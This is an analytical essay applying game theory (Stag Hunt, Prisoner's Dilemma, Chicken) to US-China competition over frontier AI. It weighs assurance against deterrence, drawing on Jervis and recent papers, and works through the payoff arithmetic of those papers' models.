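# The Stag Hunt in US-China AI Competition: Can Mutual Assurance Replace Deterrence?

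## The Stag Hunt, assurance and deterrence

The Stag Hunt, also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma, is a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, and by defecting if the other defects. Scholars of international politics use it to explain how two states that both prefer peace can end up in an arms race. Some analysts now apply it to the United States and China, whose companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies it to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that each country would choose not to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to, and will race to build it only if it expects the other to race.

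Suppose the US and China are considering an agreement to limit frontier AI development (work on the most capable models), and an adviser to one government has to judge whether it would hold. Some strategists would rather rely on threats. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The adviser has to decide whether the agreement needs such threats to hold, or whether well-founded trust could be enough.

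### Two games with the same table

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Early hunters are pursuing a deer, and each knows they will catch it only if everyone stays at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases and catches it, and cares very little that his companions have lost their deer. Rousseau attributed this to a lack of foresight, since his hunters hardly thought about the next day.

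The hunt can fail even if the hunters have foresight. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis ranks the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst: sharing the stag, chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, everyone chasing rabbits, and staying at his post while someone else leaves. Although every hunter would rather share the stag, he will leave if he expects another to do so. He might expect this because the other hunter could misunderstand the situation, give in to the temptation of a rabbit, or doubt a third member of the party. Voicing these concerns makes failure more likely because it gives the others more reason to leave early.

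In the AI version of the game, the United States and China replace the hunters. A country restrains if it keeps to an agreed limit on frontier AI development, and races if it advances as fast as possible. Its payoff is C when both restrain, T when it races alone, R when both race, and S when it restrains while its rival races. In a Stag Hunt, C > T ≥ R > S. T equals R in the simplest version, because a hare feeds one hunter equally well whether or not the others have left the stag hunt. Each cell gives the American payoff first.

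| Stag Hunt: C > T ≥ R > S | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | C, C (equilibrium) | S, T |
| US races | T, S | R, R (equilibrium) |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In the top left cell, both countries restrain and get C. Either would fall to T by racing, so neither has a reason to switch. In the top right, the United States restrains and gets S, while China races and gets T. The United States would rise to R by racing, and China would rise to C by restraining, so both have a reason to switch. The bottom left cell is the same with the countries swapped. In the bottom right, both race and get R. Either would fall to S by restraining alone, so neither has a reason to switch. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but they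 can still get stuck racing.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same four payoffs in a different order, T > C > R > S.

| Prisoner's Dilemma: T > C > R > S | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | C, C | S, T |
| US races | T, S | R, R (equilibrium) |

Mutual restraint is no longer stable, because each country gets C but could get T by racing. In the top right, the United States would still switch to racing, which moves it from S to R, but China would now keep racing because T is its best payoff. The same is true in the bottom left with the countries reversed. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome, because either country would drop from R to S by restraining alone. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both end up with R when they could have had C.

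So the two games differ only in whether a country sure of its rival's restraint would prefer C or T. The claim that both sides gain from cooperation cannot settle this, because C beats R in both games. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the AI competition a stag hunt largely because cooperation could bring greater benefits than working alone, but that is also true of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman do rank C above T, claiming that a state convinced of its rival's restraint would restrain itself too. Their illustrative payoffs are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0 (their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell). Other analysts dispute this ordering.

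An adviser can also leave C out of the comparison without noticing, and one who compares only T, R and S will always recommend racing. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. He favoured building, but never mentioned the case in which neither country built.

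### Why states that want only safety still arm

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, and leaders who mean to keep a promise cannot bind their successors to it. Jervis adds that states, unlike the hunters, face a security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies.

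When Germany built up its fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers the British view half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew, that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy in any quarrel.

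That kind of oversight makes the dilemma worse. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes any objection as a sign of bad intent. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. He and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it, so by their reasoning a Soviet protest would be evidence of aggressive plans.

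Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends most on S, how badly a state fares if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The two camps could therefore have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed entirely about Soviet intentions.

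Katzke and Futerman see the same mechanism in AI. Some American advocates want democracies to use advanced AI to secure military superiority, which they regard as a defence of liberal democracy. If superintelligence could also disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would rationally see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence.

### Fear or ambition

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains that the security dilemma provides the rational basis for what Jervis called the spiral model. Jervis contrasted this model with a deterrence model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares the two. In both models, wars result from policies that a government expected to improve its rival's behaviour but that made it worse.

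In the spiral model, the mistake is punishment. When one state threatens or penalises another, the second becomes frightened or offended and grows more aggressive. The first concludes that it was too lenient and punishes harder, so even two states with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is appeasement. An ambitious state takes a concession as proof that pressure works, so it applies more. When the other side finally refuses to concede more, the ambitious state does not believe the refusal and goes far enough to start a war. People who accept the spiral model will therefore advise conciliation, while those who accept the deterrence model will advise standing firm.

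The same event can fit both the spiral model and the deterrence model, which makes the adviser's job harder. If Beijing responds to new American restrictions on chip sales by expanding its state AI programme, the spiral model implies that the restrictions frightened China and that Washington should offer reassurance. The deterrence model implies that China wanted dominance all along and that the restrictions were too weak.

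The MIT handout lists conditions that help to choose between them. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it will read any concession as weakness. Refusing a state's demands is more dangerous when it sincerely believes they are legitimate. Conceding to a strong state is riskier, because it is more likely to think its threats won the concession. Concessions are also riskier when they add to the rival's power, because the rival can later take what it could not take before.

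AI chips look like a concession of that last kind, since whoever buys them can train stronger models. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China, critics accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong answer that global dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage. Both effects seem real, and the handout's test includes no way to weigh them against each other.

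Historical evidence does not generally favor either model. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) points out that both overestimating and underestimating a rival's hostility have led to war. British leaders in the 1930s wanted to avoid unnecessary conflict, partly because of how they thought the First World War had begun, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy might have suited a Germany content with the status quo. Historians have continued to argue about the Germany of 1914, and Jervis thought they still could not be sure whether Britain had judged its intentions correctly.

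Charles Glaser argues that the models also overlook states that are both insecure and greedy. Threats may make such a state more insecure, while concessions may make it greedier, so following either model could do harm. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera argues that Jervis ran together spirals with different causes and cures. Some come from misperception, and better information might stop those. In others, each state knows that its defences threaten its rival but builds them anyway because it sees no safer course. Diplomats cannot end that kind of spiral by talking unless something also changes about the weapons or about how much harm a state could do by cheating.

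### What assurance and deterrence change

Assurance means giving a rival good reason to believe that the other side will not exploit its restraint. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain. In terms of the tables, assurance leaves the rival's four payoffs unchanged but raises the probability that the rival assigns to the other side's restraint, while deterrence lowers the rival's payoffs from racing.

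Khrushchev offered assurance in the Cuban missile crisis. While signalling that he would withdraw his missiles, he told Kennedy that the Soviet leadership understood it could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first. Threatening to disable or destroy a rival's compute if the rival advances too far is a clear case of deterrence. Compute is the stock of chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.

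The case for replacing deterrence with assurance rests on the difference between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, even perfect assurance fails, because a rival certain of the other side's restraint still gains more from racing alone (T) than from mutual restraint (C). A credible threat can change its choice if the expected penalty for racing alone is larger than T − C. In a Stag Hunt, the rival already prefers C and lacks only confidence in the other side's restraint, so assurance could be enough without any threat.

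In practice the two tools interfere with each other. Unless a state can make mutual racing the worst outcome for its rival, Jervis expects coercion to fail in the short run, because the rival can refuse to cooperate, and to do damage in the long run, by convincing the rival that the state is aggressive. A threat meant to lower the rival's payoff from racing can therefore also lower its confidence in the state's restraint.

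Assurance sometimes has to change payoffs as well. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government that would lose credibility by breaking a public commitment has lowered its own payoff from racing, which gives its rival more reason to believe it. A state can also make its rival less vulnerable, which raises the rival's S. Around 1960 some American defense analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. The drawback was that the United States would be less able to coerce Moscow, and the Soviet Union might feel safe enough to cause trouble elsewhere. Jervis also warns against reassuring too eagerly, because a rival that thinks the other side has no choice but to cooperate can threaten to walk out unless it gets more.

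### Who is playing

The tables have two players, Washington and Beijing, but companies build most frontier models. A government that signs the agreement is promising how those companies will behave, and it can keep that promise only to the extent that it can detect and stop violations. It can control chip sales, as the H200 decision shows, and in principle large data centres. Published models are harder to control because anyone can run DeepSeek's openly licensed models on their own machines, as Babic and Wong note. Companies also make their own decisions, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to shut Chinese users out of its models. A government may therefore believe its rival's promise but doubt the rival's control over its own companies, much like Jervis's hunter who doubts a third member of the party.

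The United States may start ahead of China. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought the United States, working with its allies, was uniquely placed to develop superintelligence, though they thought China might be able to compete. Chips are one reason to expect an American advantage. Babic and Wong cite the view of Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, that American export controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking.

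A lead on either side would matter because the two countries may have different payoffs. The leading country may expect to gain more from racing alone, and the trailing country may have more to fear from restraining alone. If either country prefers T to C, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

The adviser should therefore begin by working out the game for each country separately. If both prefer C to T, the adviser should calculate how confident each must be in the other before restraint becomes the better choice, then look for evidence of the rival's intentions that could justify that confidence. The next step is to examine the promises, the means of checking them, and whether either side could answer a breakout (a secret advance by one party while the other keeps to the agreement) before it became decisive. The adviser will then know where the agreement is weak, and can compare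 it fairly with threats against a rival's compute and judge how much threat, if any, the agreement still needs.

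## Which game the two countries are playing

A country is in a Stag Hunt if it prefers mutual restraint (C) to racing alone (T), and in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it prefers racing alone. Researchers disagree about which game the United States and China are playing, mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous it is for one country to race alone and how much that country would gain by winning.

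### What the case for racing implies

Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions borrowed from people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both must also accept that a race could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, and an extreme concentration of power.

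War could start before anyone finished building the system. If Chinese leaders thought an American project would soon make their nuclear forces useless, they might launch a limited strike on data centres or chip plants rather than wait. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to avoid this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win. Washington might hide the project, but its energy use, construction and supply chains would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to be sure of winning or to spend much time on safety.

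This reasoning is plausible, but it depends on a threat. If Washington holds back only because it fears a Chinese strike on its data centres, China is deterring it. An adviser who wants to know whether assurance could work without threats should therefore estimate T without the risk of attack, then with it, and compare the two.

Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does, and it would hurt a country that raced alone even if nobody attacked it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that a decisive military advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its builder's. It would also have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead, which would leave little time to check whether existing methods of control still worked.

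They add that competition pushes states to move resources from control research to capabilities. This is a good reason to expect R to be low, but a weaker reason to expect T to be low, because a country whose rival has stopped could slow down and test its systems without falling behind.

The argument about power is a weaker reason for states to hold back. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, which would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might not preserve liberal democracy. However, a state can survive as a dictatorship, and the officials who decide whether to race may expect to be in control themselves. The danger would matter more to leaders who feared that a company or a faction of the army would take control instead.

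In Katzke and Futerman's argument, the clearest reason for ranking C above T is the assumption that states care above all about survival. In one of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore races, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. If it were sure that China would not build superintelligence, it would hold back, because racing would still carry a 10 percent risk and holding back would carry none.

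The example gives a full set of payoffs with some arithmetic that is not in their paper. Let a country's payoff be its probability of avoiding both disasters, and suppose each country is equally likely to finish first if both race. Then C = 1, T = 0.9, R = 0.45 and S = 0, which is a Stag Hunt. T would be below C even if the risk of losing control were only 1 percent, because a state that wants only to survive gains nothing by racing alone.

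Governments may want more than that. Glaser's greedy states would value dominance for its own sake. Even a government that wanted only security might doubt that an agreement would last, and prefer to end the rivalry while it could. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes that AI-based military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that expected any agreement to fail within ten years would value C less, possibly less than T.

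It is also uncertain whether AI would give either country a decisive military advantage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that if nuclear deterrence survived, states would still face significant limits on what they could impose on nuclear-armed rivals. If AI undermined deterrence, one state could dominate the others.

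If nuclear deterrence survives, winning is worth less, but the loser also has less reason to start a war, and Katzke and Futerman's argument no longer applies. They acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. An adviser therefore cannot use their ranking to assess an agreement that limits models much weaker than superintelligence.

### How much danger is enough

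*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post, gives winning a value of its own instead of assuming that only survival matters. W is the payoff from winning with an AI that stays under control, D is the negative payoff if the winner loses control, and q is the probability of losing control. If neither country builds superintelligence, both get 0. A country that builds it alone gets (1 − q)W + qD. When q > W / (W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the loss, this payoff is negative and the game is a Stag Hunt.

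The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued in a tweet that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The formula gives a threshold of 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing to the rival is not in the formula, because the rival wins in neither of the cases a country compares when choosing between C and T, but that harm does affect how much trust a country needs before it restrains itself.

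Not everyone would judge catastrophe to be nine times as bad as victory is good. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a decision-maker might see fast development as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. For that person, W might be as large as |D|, which would raise the required risk back to 50 percent. Even so, the formula corrects the common mistake of assuming that if two sides are racing, each would want to race alone. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) likewise argues that going fast may not benefit the side that does it, even if that side cares only about itself.

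Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, find that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B, by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

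Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less, neither country has a reason to leave the baseline pace while the other keeps to it, as in a Stag Hunt. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c = 1, the payoffs C, T, R and S are 6, 7, 5 and 3, so each country would accelerate alone. If c = 3, they are 6, 5, 3 and 1, so neither would.

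The comparison changes if countries also earn something from AI before AGI arrives. In a version of the model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that the baseline pace can hold even when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is more than c, provided that a country earns enough more in the meantime when both keep that pace than when it accelerates alone. If accelerating alone earns more, as it might when each new AI model attracts customers, the baseline pace holds only if c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) by a margin. These earnings matter most when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

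The model's results depend heavily on three assumptions: both countries have the same payoffs, they agree on the risks, and one country accelerating alone imposes the whole of c, so one racer is as dangerous as two. If two racers were more dangerous than one, a lone racer would have less to fear, and a Prisoner's Dilemma would be more likely.

### When the danger cancels out

A January 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that the winner would keep the prize but both sides would suffer any catastrophe, so the rational choice is to ignore the danger and try to win. Both governments end up in a "suicide region", where they know the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid of the other side getting it first.

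Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a region of the same name mathematically. In the model, two players choose when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes nearly all the gains. If its system fails, both suffer. A player deciding whether to wait compares going first with going second, and the expected harm from catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out. A larger catastrophe therefore does not make anyone wait longer, but it lowers the expected payoff of deploying early, so rational players deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions.

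The cancellation is correct for the comparison Tan makes, in which the rival is already racing and a country must choose between racing too (R) and holding back (S). The cost c also drops out of that comparison in Abraham and colleagues' model, since the rival's acceleration has already imposed it. It does not drop out of the comparison between C and T, because if the rival has stopped, a country that also stops avoids the catastrophe, while one that races alone risks it.

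Tan acknowledges this difference. He writes that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not started racing and can still choose whether to cooperate, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. The dispute is therefore about whether two countries that are already racing can agree to stop together. If they cannot, they will keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, even in a Stag Hunt. But if they can, an adviser who compares only going first with going second has left out C, as the 1903 railway memorandum did.

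The two models also imply different reactions to a serious AI accident that falls short of catastrophe. Tan expects it to change nothing, because the winner would still take nearly everything. In Abraham and colleagues' model, an accident could turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt if it persuaded both governments that c was large, but they would still have to trust each other before they stopped.

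The Lowy Institute essay concludes that trust cannot stop the race and that the game has to change. Tan suggests making developers liable for catastrophes and having the winner share the prize. Like a deterrent threat, both measures would make racing alone less attractive.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race to achieve AGI even when achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Both governments could therefore prefer restraint while their companies kept racing.

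### Turning one game into the other

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies an agreement to pause frontier AI and assumes that each country is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper is therefore not evidence that they are in one, and Gan notes that the values it gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. Its formulas can still help test the assumption because they include both the danger of racing and the value of winning.

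Let Y be the value of surviving and Z the additional value of having full strategic control. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. In Gan's baseline, the countries share control equally if they both restrain or both race, so the payoffs are:

- C = (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − cost of pausing
- T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − cost of racing
- R = (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − cost of racing
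- S = (1 − p₁)Y − cost of pausing

Gan sets Y at 1 and Z at 4. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 if both countries pause, 0.2 if one races and 0.4 if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. So C is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, T is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, R is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, and S is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because T > C > R > S, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. T is higher than C because a country that races alone gets all of the control instead of half, while the risk of catastrophe rises by only 10 percentage points.

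The game can become a Stag Hunt if a lone racer is more dangerous and everything else stays the same. Gan does not calculate this case, but the paper's formulas can be applied to it. T becomes 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8, which equals C when p₁ is 0.34. Above that, T is less than C and the game is a Stag Hunt. At 0.4, where one racer is as dangerous as two, the payoffs are 2.5, 2.2, 1.0 and 0.4.

| Change from Gan's baseline | C | T | R | S | Game |
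|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Risk from one racer is 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stag Hunt |
| Risk from one racer is 0.4 and control is worth 8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Risk from two racers is 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| Control is worth 1 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

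In the third row, doubling the value of control brings back the Prisoner's Dilemma even though the danger is still high. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, objects to a safety treaty on similar grounds. He argues that if both governments believed in AI's power enough to take its dangers seriously, they would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake. In Gan's terms, p₁ and Z would rise together, so greater awareness of the danger might not bring the countries closer to a Stag Hunt.

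In these formulas, racing alone is the worse bet once p₁ is above 0.55, however large the prize Z becomes, because a country that restrains expects to keep half of the control with a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The LessWrong post has no such limit, because its countries get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. An adviser therefore has to ask what each country would keep during a pause and what it could expect afterwards.

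The fourth row is a game of Chicken, which Babic and Wong illustrate with the drivers who race towards a cliff in *Rebel Without a Cause*. Each driver wants to keep going if the other swerves, but would rather swerve than have both go over the edge. In the AI version, a country would race alone if it could, but would not join a race that its rival had already started. It would therefore have trouble convincing its rival that it would respond to cheating by racing.

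So much depends on p₁, especially on whether one racer is nearly as dangerous as two. In a separate simulation of AI development by Gan, a leading country at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, not counting its rival, and the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race. This is weak evidence that one racer accounts for most of the danger, because the 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 80 percent partly reflects a further assumption that the danger ends when either country finishes.

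A country that races alone in breach of an agreement may work in secret and hurry to finish before anyone finds out, even though no competitor is rushing it. It would also have trouble asking outside experts to check its systems. A secret project might therefore be more dangerous than an open one at the same level of capability, so an adviser should not assume that p₁ is low just because only one country is racing.

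### What each side means by cooperation

Some of the disagreement about the game arises because writers have different kinds of cooperation, or "stags," in mind, not because they view risk differently. For example, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other.

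| Source | What cooperation means | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Neither country builds superintelligence | Stag Hunt |
| The LessWrong post | Neither country builds superintelligence | Stag Hunt above a certain level of risk |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both develop AGI at a baseline pace | Either, depending on the risk and the prize |
| Gan | Both pause capability research and continue safety research | Prisoner's Dilemma, by assumption |
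| Babic and Wong | Both avoid dangerous mistakes and gain from commercial AI | Stag Hunt |
| Root | Both avoid sabotage and gain economically | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Babic and Wong's goals are the furthest from the agreement the adviser is considering. They want the two countries to avoid errors such as overestimating the threat they pose to each other or using AI recklessly in a conflict, and to profit from commercial AI that benefits the wider public. Neither goal requires either country to stop training more capable models. The United States and China could warn each other about accidents and trade in chips while racing as fast as possible.

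They also base their claim on the kind of good that AI is. The owner of a model can exclude people from using it, but one person's use does not prevent another's. This is a fair description of a chatbot, and a good reason to think both countries can benefit from the same technology. But two countries cannot both have a decisive military advantage over each other. So the United States and China could be in a Stag Hunt over accidents and trade and in a Prisoner's Dilemma over superintelligence.

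The two kinds of cooperation could still support each other. If a country that broke a limit on frontier AI also lost access to valuable trade, it would gain less by racing alone, and T might fall below C. But losing trade would be a penalty for cheating, so relying on it would be a mild form of deterrence.

Katzke and Futerman and the LessWrong post mean the same thing by cooperation, which is close to what the adviser has in mind. The evidence for a Stag Hunt is therefore strongest for an agreement not to build superintelligence, and weaker for limits on less capable systems, where both the danger and the prize are smaller. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) is more cautious than either, warning that AGI development may become a Prisoner's Dilemma without intervention. This leaves open the possibility that governments could change the game.

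### When the countries are in different games

Suppose that American leaders put the risk from a lone racer at 0.2 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.4, with Gan's other values the same for both. The United States then does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 3.2 (T) instead of 2.5 (C) if China holds back, and 1.0 (R) instead of 0.6 (S) if China races. China would hold back if the United States did, because it would get 2.5 instead of 2.2. But Chinese leaders who understand the American position will race too, because China gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.4 by holding back alone. Each country ends up with 1.0, when each would have had 2.5 if both had held back.

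More assurance from China would not help. For both countries to be in a Stag Hunt, the American payoff from racing alone would have to fall by more than 0.7, or American leaders would have to believe that the risk was above 0.34. The roles could just as easily be reversed. Either way, only one country needs deterring, and threatening the other could do harm without changing the outcome.

If either government doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, it will be more tempted to race. With all three risks at zero, C is 2.8 and T is 4.2, so a country gains 1.4 by racing alone, twice as much as in Gan's baseline. A promise from its rival would not persuade such a government to join a Stag Hunt, because it would first need evidence that the danger was real.

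A lead in the race could also put the countries in different games, but it is hard to say which of them would be more tempted to cheat. Suppose that in Gan's formulas the leading country has 70 percent of the control whenever both restrain or both race. Its payoff from mutual restraint (C) rises to 3.22, just above the 3.2 it would get by racing while the other restrains (T). The trailing country's C falls to 1.78, so it would be tempted to break a pause that the leader would be content to keep. In the LessWrong post's model, the leader may instead be the one to refuse. If it expects to win and thinks the danger is small, it may prefer even mutual racing to mutual restraint, because restraint gives it nothing. An adviser therefore needs to know whether the agreement would preserve the lead before deciding which government will be harder to satisfy.

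Assuming that the rival sees the same risks can hide these differences. Abraham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and say that different perceptions would change the result. The LessWrong post supports its case for a Stag Hunt with statements from Western AI executives. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero". For China, the post cites only a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" risks, and the author admits that the reference is hard to interpret. The executives also do not speak for Washington, so their estimates are weak evidence of what either government would do.

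In the example with different risk estimates, a Chinese adviser who assumed that American leaders shared Beijing's estimate of 0.4 would conclude that both countries were in a Stag Hunt. The adviser might recommend restraint, and the United States would then race alone, leaving China with its worst payoff, which is also 0.4. An American adviser who assumed that Beijing shared Washington's estimate of 0.2 would conclude that China could not be trusted to hold back, and might recommend threats. But China would have held back if it had expected the United States to do the same, and threats would give it less reason to expect that.

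## How confident each side must be

Two countries in a Stag Hunt can still end up racing. An adviser who has ruled out a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore needs to know how confident each country must be that the other will hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice.

Let p be the probability, in one country's judgement, that its rival will restrain. If the country restrains, it gets C when the rival does the same and S when the rival races, so it can expect pC + (1 − p)S. If it races, it can expect pT + (1 − p)R. Restraint is the better choice when

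p(C − T) > (1 − p)(R − S)

Here C − T is what a country loses by racing when its rival would have restrained, and R − S is what it loses by restraining when its rival races. Setting the two sides equal gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraining is the better choice:

p* = (R − S) / ((R − S) + (C − T))

The confidence each side needs depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If R − S is twice C − T, each side must believe the odds of the rival's restraint are at least two to one, a probability of about 67 percent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, C − T is negative, so no level of confidence is enough to justify restraint.

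The probability p must account for everything that could lead the rival country to race, including things its leaders do not want. Suppose Beijing's restraint depends on five companies, and each has a 90 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is only 59 percent, even if Washington fully trusts the Chinese government.

### One table, two thresholds

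With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs (C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0), R − S is 1 and C − T is 8, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 11 percent. A government with these payoffs would hold back even if it thought its rival was seven times as likely to race as to hold back.

The paper's printed table needs correcting before anyone uses it. It shows "2,0" where the row player cooperates and the column player defects, and "0,2" where they do the reverse. Game theorists normally put the row player's payoff first. Read that way, a country gets 2 for restraining alone and 0 for racing alone, so restraint would be its best choice whether its rival races (2 is more than 1) or restrains (10 is more than 0). That would make restraint a dominant choice, and neither country would need any trust. But the paper's text says that a player should defect if the other defects, so the threshold of 1/9 depends on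 reading the column player's payoff first.

The value of S is a more serious problem. Katzke and Futerman write that a state determined to survive treats being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst case. Yet in their table, restraining alone is only one point worse than a mutual race. If S is −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, R − S rises to 11 and the threshold becomes 11/19, about 58 percent. The −10 is arbitrary. An S of −7 would give 50 percent, and −100 would give 93 percent.

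The best defence of the lower threshold is that a mutual race could also end in the worst outcome. A country that joins the race may still lose it, or lose control of its own AI system. If R were −9 when S was −10, the threshold would be 1/9 again. An adviser must therefore judge how much joining a race that a rival had already started would improve a country's prospects. If joining would hardly help, the country can hold back even if it has little trust that its rival will do the same.

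### Does a more dangerous race need less trust?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side must be that the other will hold back. They think a race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, so they conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

The gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, C − R, does not appear in the formula. It stays at 9 when S falls from 0 to −10, while the threshold rises from 11 to 58 percent. Danger reduces the trust a country needs if it makes racing worse (by lowering T or R) and leaves S unchanged.

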